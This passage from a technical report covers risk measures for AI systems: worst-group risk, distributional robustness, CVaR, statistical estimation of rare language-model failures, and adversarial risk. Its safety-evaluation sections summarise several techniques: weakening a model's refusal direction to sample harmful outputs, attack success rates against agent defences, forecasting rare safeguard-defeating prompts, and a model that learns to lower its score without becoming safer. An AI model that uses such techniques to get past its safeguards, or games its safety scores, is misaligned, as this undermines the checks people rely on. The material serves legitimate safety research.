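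The algorithm gives each group a weight. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats both steps. With ordinary settings, this did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which was 41.1% for both ERM and group DRO. A large neural network can fit nearly every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in every group. Its errors appear only on new examples, so the algorithm has nothing to correct during training.

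Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. They also added a term proportional to 1/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group, because small groups have larger gaps between training and test performance. The finite-class bound for ERM depends on n in the same way. In the table, "equal sampling" means ordinary training with examples drawn equally often from each group.

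| Dataset | Smallest group in training data | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

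Group DRO lost at most 3.5 points of average accuracy and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Later experiments suggest that less of this gain came from the new objective. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest one, which leaves 224 pictures for Waterbirds. Across four datasets, this gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for ERM. Group DRO was clearly better than balancing only on MultiNLI. ERM itself reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group after a search over more training settings. Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. Without labels at that stage, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points.

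In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. Without group labels, group DRO used the classes instead and raised average worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 64.5%. More than half of that gain came from one collection of chest X-rays, and on five datasets worst-group accuracy was lower than with ERM. Overall, the algorithms helped when an irrelevant feature was correlated with the answer or when some answers were rare. They helped little when certain kinds of people or objects were rare in the training data, and not at all when those were missing from it.

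Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that their predictions of some class were correct less often. In a hospital, such a model might miss fewer ill patients in the worst group but raise more false alarms.

Researchers now apply the method to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a small test on mathematics problems, the method raised a model's first-attempt success rate on the worst group of problems from about 33.9% to 39.6%.

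### When people leave a service that fails them

So far the mix of users has been fixed, but people may abandon a service that often fails them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join the speech recognizer every month, and the share of users who leave each month equals their group's error rate. A group stops growing when 1,000 of its users leave each month. With the first model, this happens at 50,000 users in the group with 2% errors and 2,500 in the group with 40% errors. The minority is then 4.8% of users, even though the same number of people join from each group.

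The model's errors have thus produced the mix of users that gives it a low average error. If the developer had started with equal groups, the first model's average error would have been 21%, and the developer would have chosen the second model. Each group would then have settled at 20,000 users.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that even groups that start equal in size may not stay equal. In one of their examples, a model outputs a single number for all users, the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. Users stay with probability e^(−loss). When the groups are equal in size, the best output is 0 and both have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger, the best output moves towards that group's answer, so the group's loss falls and more of its members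 stay. A small imbalance grows by about 10% in each round of retraining.

They also simulated a classifier with two equally large groups. Under ERM, one group's accuracy usually collapsed after about 300 rounds. Their remedy, which gives extra weight to examples with high losses without using group labels, kept accuracy at about 80%.

To test the remedy on people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten autocomplete systems on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using one of these systems and asked whether they would use it again. For the African-American English tweets, the remedy raised estimated retention from 0.7 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with a slight fall for the other tweets.

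The researchers only simulated workers staying or leaving over time, using the survey answers. The workers who typed a group's tweets also did not have to belong to that group. The study therefore shows how minimizing the average can drive people away, but not how often this happens in real services.

### Risk and uncertainty

Developers often don't know the mix of users, and sometimes have little basis for estimating it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) also traces the distinction to John Maynard Keynes in the same year. Knight's meaning of "risk" is narrower than either of the two in this report's opening section, since it doesn't involve loss or harm.

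Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the distinction affects people's choices. One urn contains 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another contains 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and likewise for blue. No single probability explains both choices, because red and blue would each need a probability below one half in the second urn. The choices do make sense if people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays €100 has a lowest expected value of €30 on either colour, compared with €50 from the first urn.

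Distributional robustness applies this reasoning to losses. The developer states a set 𝒬 of distributions that might be the true one and chooses the model with the smallest value of

largest E_Q[L(h(X), Y)] over all Q in 𝒬

Kuhn and colleagues credit the method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The criterion is ordinary statistical risk when the set contains a single distribution, and worst-group risk when it contains every mix of a list of groups.

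The criterion is still an expected loss, but it is calculated under the distribution in the set that gives the model the highest expected loss. That distribution can differ from model to model, so robust training may not be equivalent to minimizing any single average. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 for one group and 1 for another, model B has the reverse, and model C has 0.6 for both. Model C has the smallest worst-group risk. But however the developer weights the two groups, either A or B has an average loss of at most 0.5, so C never has the lowest weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to explain why fixed group weights may fail for neural networks.

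Wald's theory avoids this gap by allowing random choices, or mixed strategies. Tossing a coin for each user to decide between A and B gives both groups an expected loss of 0.5, which is better than model C's. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies a mixed strategy to system prompts, the standing instructions for a language model, because the quality of an answer can depend on how a user phrases the question.

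### Choosing the set of distributions

The recommendation depends on which distributions are in the set. Suppose the developer of the speech recognizer is unsure of the minority's share. If the share is between 3% and 7%, the first model's largest average error is 4.7%, so it is still the robust choice. If the share could be as high as 10%, the first model's largest average error is 5.8%, so the second model is the robust choice.

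Without a list of groups, analysts can specify a set of distributions in several ways. Scarf's approach includes every distribution with a given mean and variance, some of which may be implausible. Suppose a helpline receives an average of 1,000 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 100. Under a normal distribution, the chance of 1,300 or more calls in a day is about 0.13%. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, it can be as high as 10%. Planning for those distributions would be expensive, and the helpline's records might rule them out.

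In a second approach, the developer chooses a maximum distance from the observed data and includes every distribution within it. Some measures of distance allow the probabilities of observed cases to change, while others allow the cases themselves to change, which connects the method to the altered inputs of adversarial risk. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the maximum distance shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and the observed distribution approaches the true one, robust training becomes ordinary risk minimization.

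Shrinking the set of distributions as the sample grows is reasonable if the only problem is a small sample. Hu, Niu and colleagues (*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, 2016) keep the set's size fixed because they want protection against a real change in the distribution between training and use, which more training data don't provide. Someone has to choose that size by judging how large a change is plausible.

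A wide set of distributions can also fail to protect the people it was meant to protect. Suppose the set contains every distribution in which no request is more than 20 times as probable as in the data. It then includes the distribution of requests from any group that makes at least 5% of them, such as the speech recognizer's minority. The largest expected loss over the set is the average loss over the worst 5% of requests, a tail average. The first model makes errors on 3.9% of all requests, so errors make up 78% of its worst 5%. For the second model, errors make up all of the worst 5%. The robust criterion therefore ranks the first model ahead, as the ordinary average does.

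Hu and colleagues proved that this happens for a broad family of such sets under the zero-one loss. The robust risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary risk, as long as the robust risk is below 1. They recommend building assumptions about the likely change into the set. Changing the unit can also help. If each case is a user, and the loss is the share of that user's many requests that go wrong, the worst 5% of users have an error rate of about 40% with the first model and about 5% with the second.

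Mistakes in the data also cause trouble for robust training, because it gives more weight to examples with high losses, and mislabelled examples often have high losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict reoffending from 5,049 records. Two robust methods that don't use group labels were less accurate than ERM, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. When the researchers removed 1,000 hard-to-fit records, both methods became stable. When they then gave 20% of the remaining records false labels, both methods got worse again.

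Zhai and colleagues ignore the examples with the highest losses, up to a chosen fraction of the data, and apply robust training to the rest. This remedy improved results on three datasets, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean. A correct record from an unusual person can also have a high loss, so the filter may discard data from the people the method should protect. Hashimoto and colleagues had already warned that bad data can resemble a minority group. *Contextures* (2025), which also presents the remedy, calls good performance under a changed distribution "extremely hard" to achieve.

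If the set of distributions is too narrow, the robust risk can be too low. If the developer assumes that the minority's share is at most 7% and it later reaches 20%, the first model's average error is 9.6%, about twice the supposed maximum. Reweighting observed cases also cannot account for a group that is missing from the data, so a robust risk of 5% is little evidence of how well the model works for speakers of a dialect that the developer never recorded.

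### How the worst group changes what counts as harm

Worst-group risk can reveal a failure that affects too few people to change the mean much. The speech recognizer's 40% error rate determines the worst-group risk whether the minority makes up 5% of users or 0.5%, provided the developer has identified the group. Hashimoto and colleagues compare the idea to John Rawls's principle that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible.

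They acknowledge that the objections to Rawls also apply to minimizing the worst group's risk. For example, a model with an error rate of 39% for everyone has a lower worst-group risk than one with 40% for the minority and 2% for everyone else. Few people would choose the first model, because it lowers the error rate by one point for 5% of users and raises it by 37 points for the other 95%. A developer can avoid such choices by setting a limit on the worst group's risk and minimizing the average within that limit, much as Wald suggested separate limits for different kinds of error.

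Hashimoto and colleagues also consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. It gives extra weight to people with high losses, who may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. If developers know which groups these are, they can measure each group's risk directly.

The criterion still averages losses within each group, so systems A and B from the first section would have equal risks if each served a single group. Dividing the users into smaller groups would distinguish the two systems only if system B's one very severe error were typical of some group that the developer could identify in advance.

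## Tail measures and the estimation of rare failures

An analyst can compute a tail measure without a list of groups by sorting outcomes by loss and looking only at the worst. The worst 0.1% of a million requests is 1,000. For system A, all of these have a loss of 1, so their average loss is 1. For system B, 999 have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 9,001, so their average loss is 10. The two systems have the same statistical risk, but the average loss in system B's tail is ten times as high.

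### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Banks have long used a measure called value at risk (VaR). For a stated worst fraction β of losses, VaR is the smallest number that no more than that fraction exceed. With β at 0.1%, it is 1 for system A, because 1% of its requests have a loss above zero. It is 0 for system B, because exactly 0.1% do. System B therefore looks safer, and it would look just as safe if its one severe error had a loss of nine million, because VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the losses in it are.

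Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which some writers call expected shortfall, is the average loss within the worst fraction β. A common definition is the mean of all losses at or above VaR, but it breaks down when many outcomes have the same loss. System B's VaR is 0, so all of its million requests are at or above it, and their mean is 0.01 instead of 10. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000, and later showed that it also works in such cases:

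CVaR_β(L) = smallest value, over all c, of c + E[max(L − c, 0)] ÷ β

The number c is a trial threshold. Raising c slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(L > c) ÷ β. The total therefore falls as long as P(L > c) is greater than β, and it reaches its minimum at VaR. For system A, a threshold of 0 gives 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10, and a threshold of 1 gives the minimum, 1. For system B, thresholds of 0 and 1 both give 10.

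The formula made CVaR practical for training because a developer can adjust the model and the threshold c together, without first working out which outcomes belong to the tail. However, only examples with losses above c affect the model. With β at 5%, that is about one example in twenty, so training is noisier than ordinary ERM on the same data.

### From the average to the maximum

The choice of β determines what CVaR measures:

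| Worst fraction | Number of requests | CVaR of system A | CVaR of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1 | 9,001 |

CVaR equals the statistical risk at 100% and the largest loss at the smallest possible fraction. The two systems' CVaRs differ only for fractions below 1%. For the worst 5%, both have a CVaR of 0.2.

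CVaR is also an expected loss, but under a different distribution. System B's CVaR of 10 is its expected loss if the worst 1,000 requests are equally likely and no others occur. CVaR is thus the tail average from the previous section's discussion of distributional robustness, where a request may become at most 1/β times as probable as it was.

Requests outside the tail get a probability of zero, so their losses don't count. A system with a loss of 1 on every request has a CVaR of 1 at 0.1%, the same as system A, which makes no error on 99% of requests. Choosing between systems therefore requires the average loss as well as CVaR.

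### Coherent measures of risk

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for a measure of financial risk, and called a measure that satisfies all of them coherent. For a measure ρ of losses, the conditions are:

- If L₁ is never larger than L₂, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
- Adding a certain loss of k raises the measure by k, so ρ(L + k) = ρ(L) + k.
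- Multiplying every loss by a positive number k multiplies the measure by k, so ρ(kL) = kρ(L).
- Combining two sources of loss does not create extra risk, so ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

VaR breaks the last condition. Suppose a company runs two independent AI services, each with a 4% chance per year of a failure that costs €1 million. At 5%, each service has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so their combined VaR is €1 million. If a regulator limited VaR, the company could meet the limit by having its services assessed separately. CVaR doesn't allow this, because it is €800,000 for each service and about €1.03 million for both together, which is less than the sum.

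CVaR satisfies all four conditions, but so do the ordinary average and the maximum, so coherence is not a reason to prefer CVaR to either. The third condition is debatable for safety because it implies that if every accident killed ten times as many people, the risk would be ten times as great. Someone especially averse to large disasters would disagree, unless the loss already reflected that aversion.

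### Ranking language models by their worst responses

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 language models. Each model received the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, and three language models rated every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. *SHARP* converted these ratings into four scores h between 0 and 1, and added up −ln(1 − h) over the four. A model's main score is the average of this total over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The table gives five of the results.

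| Model | Average over all prompts | Average over worst 5% | 95% interval for worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide important differences in the tail, but their results give this only limited support. On their prompts, ranking the 11 models by average gives the same order as ranking them by tail, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose intervals overlap, swap places. They present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a pair whose order depends on the measure, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both.

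The test also covers only the less extreme part of the tail. Each model answered each prompt once, so a failure that occurs in one response in 100,000 would probably not appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score, was also one of the judges. This seems to have mattered little, since removing it from the panel changed the order of only three of the 55 pairs of models.

### Penalties and limits

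A developer can use a tail measure as a penalty, by minimizing E[L] + λ × CVaR for some positive weight λ, or as a limit, by minimizing the average loss among models whose CVaR does not exceed a set value. With a penalty, a large enough improvement in the average loss can offset a worse tail, whereas a limit excludes any model that exceeds it, however low its average loss.

A limit on CVaR can lead a developer to choose a model that a penalty on CVaR would not, whatever the penalty's weight λ. Suppose model 1 has an average loss of 0.010 and a CVaR of 10, model 2 has 0.025 and 5, and model 3 has 0.030 and 1. If the limit is 6, the developer rejects model 1 and chooses model 2, which has a lower average loss than model 3. With a penalty, model 2 is never the best choice, because it scores better than model 1 only if λ is above 0.003 and better than model 3 only if λ is below 0.00125.

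Setting a penalty requires deciding how much weight to give severe losses relative to average losses. A limit, like Wald's separate bounds, avoids this decision but may rule out every available model. Abhishek and colleagues recommend a limit. If the limit on their score were 4, five of the 11 models would pass, though the interval for one of them, Qwen3-235B, runs from 3.34 to 4.67.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) limit the tail risk of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Each task has a single budget for safety costs. Before each step, their system generates several possible outcomes of the proposed action, scores the cost of each, and takes a weighted average of the highest costs. Larger costs get larger weights, which makes the average a "spectral" risk measure. CVaR is the spectral measure with equal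 weights throughout the tail. If the average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. After repeated rejections, it ends the task with a safe reply.

Sharing the budget accounts for risks that build up over several steps. With a budget of 20, two steps with a tail cost of 7 each leave 6, so the system would reject a third step with the same tail cost. A separate limit of 10 for each step would allow all three.

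Pan and colleagues also tried a version that used the average cost instead of the tail. When the user's request contained malicious instructions, attacks succeeded 45% of the time with the tail measure, 79% with the average cost and 77% with no defence, averaged over four models. This result favours the tail measure, but the comparison may be uneven, because the average of a set of costs is never higher than the average of its tail, so the same budget sets a looser limit on the average.

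The method also works only if the generated outcomes include the dangerous one. Pan and colleagues recommend using roughly the worst 5% of outcomes. With 20 samples, their formula uses the two highest costs. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 2% chance of appearing among 20 samples, and it has no effect on the result if it doesn't appear.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Ordinary testing has the same difficulty. If a tester draws 10,000 of system B's million requests at random, the chance of missing the severe error is 99%. A tester who misses it will see about ten errors, each with a loss of 1, and estimate a risk of about 0.001 and a CVaR of about 1 at 0.1%. For system A, the tester will see about 100 errors and estimate a risk of about 0.01 and a CVaR of 1. System B will therefore appear to have a tenth of system A's risk and about the same CVaR.

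A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, this chance must be at most 0.05 when p is 10⁻⁶:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3,000,000

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. If one failure occurs, the same bound takes about 4.7 million trials. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million trials.

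A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a tester has to sample many responses to each prompt as well as try many prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

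### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of trials by sampling from a version of the model that causes harm more often, and then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, let q(x) be the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

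P(harmful response) = E_q[h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)]

where E_q is the average over responses from the unsafe version.

Suppose harmful responses have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight p(x) ÷ q(x) of 0.001, the estimated probability under the original model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true value. With 500 responses from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

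The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. It is imprecise if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original would give, because those responses have very large weights when they do appear, and one of them can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues make their unsafe version by weakening a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusal. They tune how much to weaken it, because more weakening produces harmful responses more often but also makes the responses less like the original model's.

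They report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which give imprecise estimates for rare harms. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with any rate between about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 540. They left out requests whose ordinary samples contained no harmful response. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which a test of this size could not confirm.

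An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general effect on a subset of 100 requests. With 100 samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests, and to 61% with the most harmful rewording.

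The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. The researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling can also be applied to prompts, by drawing more of the prompts that are likely to cause a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this with a method that doesn't need to find a failure, using very small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most probable output when its input consisted of random tokens from a known distribution.

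The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many ordinary samples, an output with a probability of one in 10 million has a 0.65% chance of appearing at least once.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model just before it produces its output. In its main version, the researchers split the numbers from each run into two uncorrelated parts. They combined the first part from every run with the second part from every other, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. It can be accurate even if no real run produced that output, provided the two parts are independent. This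 is an assumption, because uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other.

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a loss function for the estimates themselves. Squared error would hardly distinguish an estimate of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻⁹, so they used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This suits safety testing, where underestimating a failure is usually the worse mistake. By this measure, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

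Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the failure and gives an estimate of zero if it finds none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tends to overestimate them because the two parts are not independent. It also describes a way to break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion could be the product of nine conditional probabilities of one in ten, each easy to measure. If each factor has an independent error of 10%, the errors combine to about 30% in the product.

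### Extrapolating from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. This is the VaR of the elicitation probability at a worst fraction of 1/n, and it indicates how dangerous the worst of n prompts is likely to be.

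The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to the score −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls nearly in a straight line in the upper tail, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

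Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Under the straight-line assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably show no failures, but under this forecast a set of 100,000 may contain a prompt that fails one time in ten.

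Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method with computer-generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

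These tests favoured the method in two ways. First, the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, whereas a developer has to guess what real users will ask. Second, most tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than the probability that the model gives any useful instructions. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing these measures with their importance-sampling estimates.

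Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined where the forecasts go wrong. Random variation in the highest scores makes the forecasts slightly too high on average, which is consistent with the 34% figure. A tail that bends away from the straight line can make them too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that defeats the safeguards, a test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of them, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include about 20. When the test includes none, the line describes only ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

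The same error can occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's response to a user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

A forecast from common prompts cannot succeed if a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make such forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the deployment set from the test set, and use the squared error of the forecast as the training loss.

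Minimizing this loss can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one experiment, a language model had a secret password and instructions not to reveal it. With a fixed split of the prompts and no safeguard against raising the scores, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum then let a score influence the model only in the direction that would lower that score.

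With this safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest probability of revealing the password. Training the model only to keep the password secret lowered that probability about as much, but reduced the forecast error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15, so the method's advantage depends on the task.

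Results on the toxic prompts were more modest. The first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. To check this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none. If the samples were independent, this shows only that the trained model's rate is below about 1 in 2,700, so estimates of the rarest failures still depend on the forecast.

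### Heavy tails and unreliable severity scores

The methods above estimate how probable a failure is, but the severity of failures can also have a heavy tail. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is x⁻ᵃ for every x of at least 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the mean loss is a ÷ (a − 1), which is 3 when a is 1.5 and 11 when a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. CVaR is then also infinite, whatever fraction of the worst losses it averages, because the average of the worst losses cannot be below the overall average. VaR remains finite, but it doesn't measure how severe the losses beyond it are.

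An average calculated from data is always finite, so it doesn't clearly show when the true mean is infinite. With an infinite mean, the sample average keeps rising as the sample grows, mostly in sudden jumps when a new largest loss appears. Real harms do have a maximum, such as the number of people alive, but the mean may then depend heavily on that maximum. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is x^−0.5 for every x of at least 1. If every loss above 1 million counts as 1 million, the mean is about 2,000. If the cap is 100 million, the mean is about 20,000. In this case, the analyst's assumed maximum affects the estimate more than the observed losses do.

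Extrapolation still requires such assumptions. Several curves may fit a few thousand observations equally well yet differ by orders of magnitude at the one-in-a-billion level. Data from that range would show which curve is right, but extrapolation is needed because those data are missing.

When a language model rates severity, the results also depend on how analysts convert its ratings into losses. In Abhishek and colleagues' formula, a score of 0.9 on one kind of harm adds 2.3 to the total, while a score of 1 adds 13.8. The formula takes a logarithm that would be infinite at a score of 1, so they add one millionth inside it. With one thousandth instead, a score of 1 would add only 6.9. CVaR is especially sensitive to this choice because it averages over the prompts with the highest scores. Abhishek and colleagues therefore treat their results as comparisons between models, not as estimates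 of harm in the world.

A judge's mistakes can outnumber the failures it is meant to find. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is one in a million and a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful. Even with unlimited samples, the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. People can check the responses that the judge labels as harmful and remove the false alarms. They are much less likely to discover the harmful responses it misses, because those remain among millions of ordinary ones.

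## Adversarial risk

The estimates of rare failures in the previous section concern ordinary use, where a dangerous input turns up only as often as chance brings it. Someone who wants a model to fail can look for such an input and submit it on purpose. Adversarial risk is the expected loss when an opponent may alter each input within stated limits:

R_adv(h) = E[ largest value of L(h(x′), Y) over all x′ in N(X) ]

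N(X) is the allowed set for the input X. For a photograph, it might contain every image in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most 3% of the full range. N(X) includes X itself, so adversarial risk is never lower than statistical risk.

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 photographs. It misclassifies 40 of them unaltered and would misclassify another 260 if each were changed in some allowed way. Under the zero-one loss, its statistical risk is 0.04 and its adversarial risk is 0.30. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) divides the adversarial risk into natural error (0.04) and boundary error (0.26).

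Adversarial risk is still an average over photographs, unlike the largest loss over all possible inputs, which is 1 for this detector. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat adversarial risk as a workable substitute for that largest loss. Nobody can search every possible image, and a tester would also need to know the right answer for each one. If the allowed changes are small enough, the altered image has the same right answer as the original.

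### The order of the maximum and the expectation

In Wald's minimax criterion, the maximum stands outside the expectation, because Nature chooses one distribution for the whole problem. In adversarial risk, it stands inside. Suppose a model receives two equally likely inputs, and an opponent can make two possible changes, each of which breaks a different input:

| | Loss on input 1 | Loss on input 2 | Expected loss |
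|---|---|---|---|
| Change A for every input | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Change B for every input | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The worse change for each input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs and 100 possible changes, each of which causes a loss of 1 on a different input and 0 on the others. An opponent who must apply the same change to every input can cause an expected loss of only 0.01, while one who sees each input before choosing a change can cause a loss of 1 every time. In general, the largest expected loss from a single change can never exceed the expected value of the largest loss on each input. The two are equal only if some single change is among the worst for almost every input.

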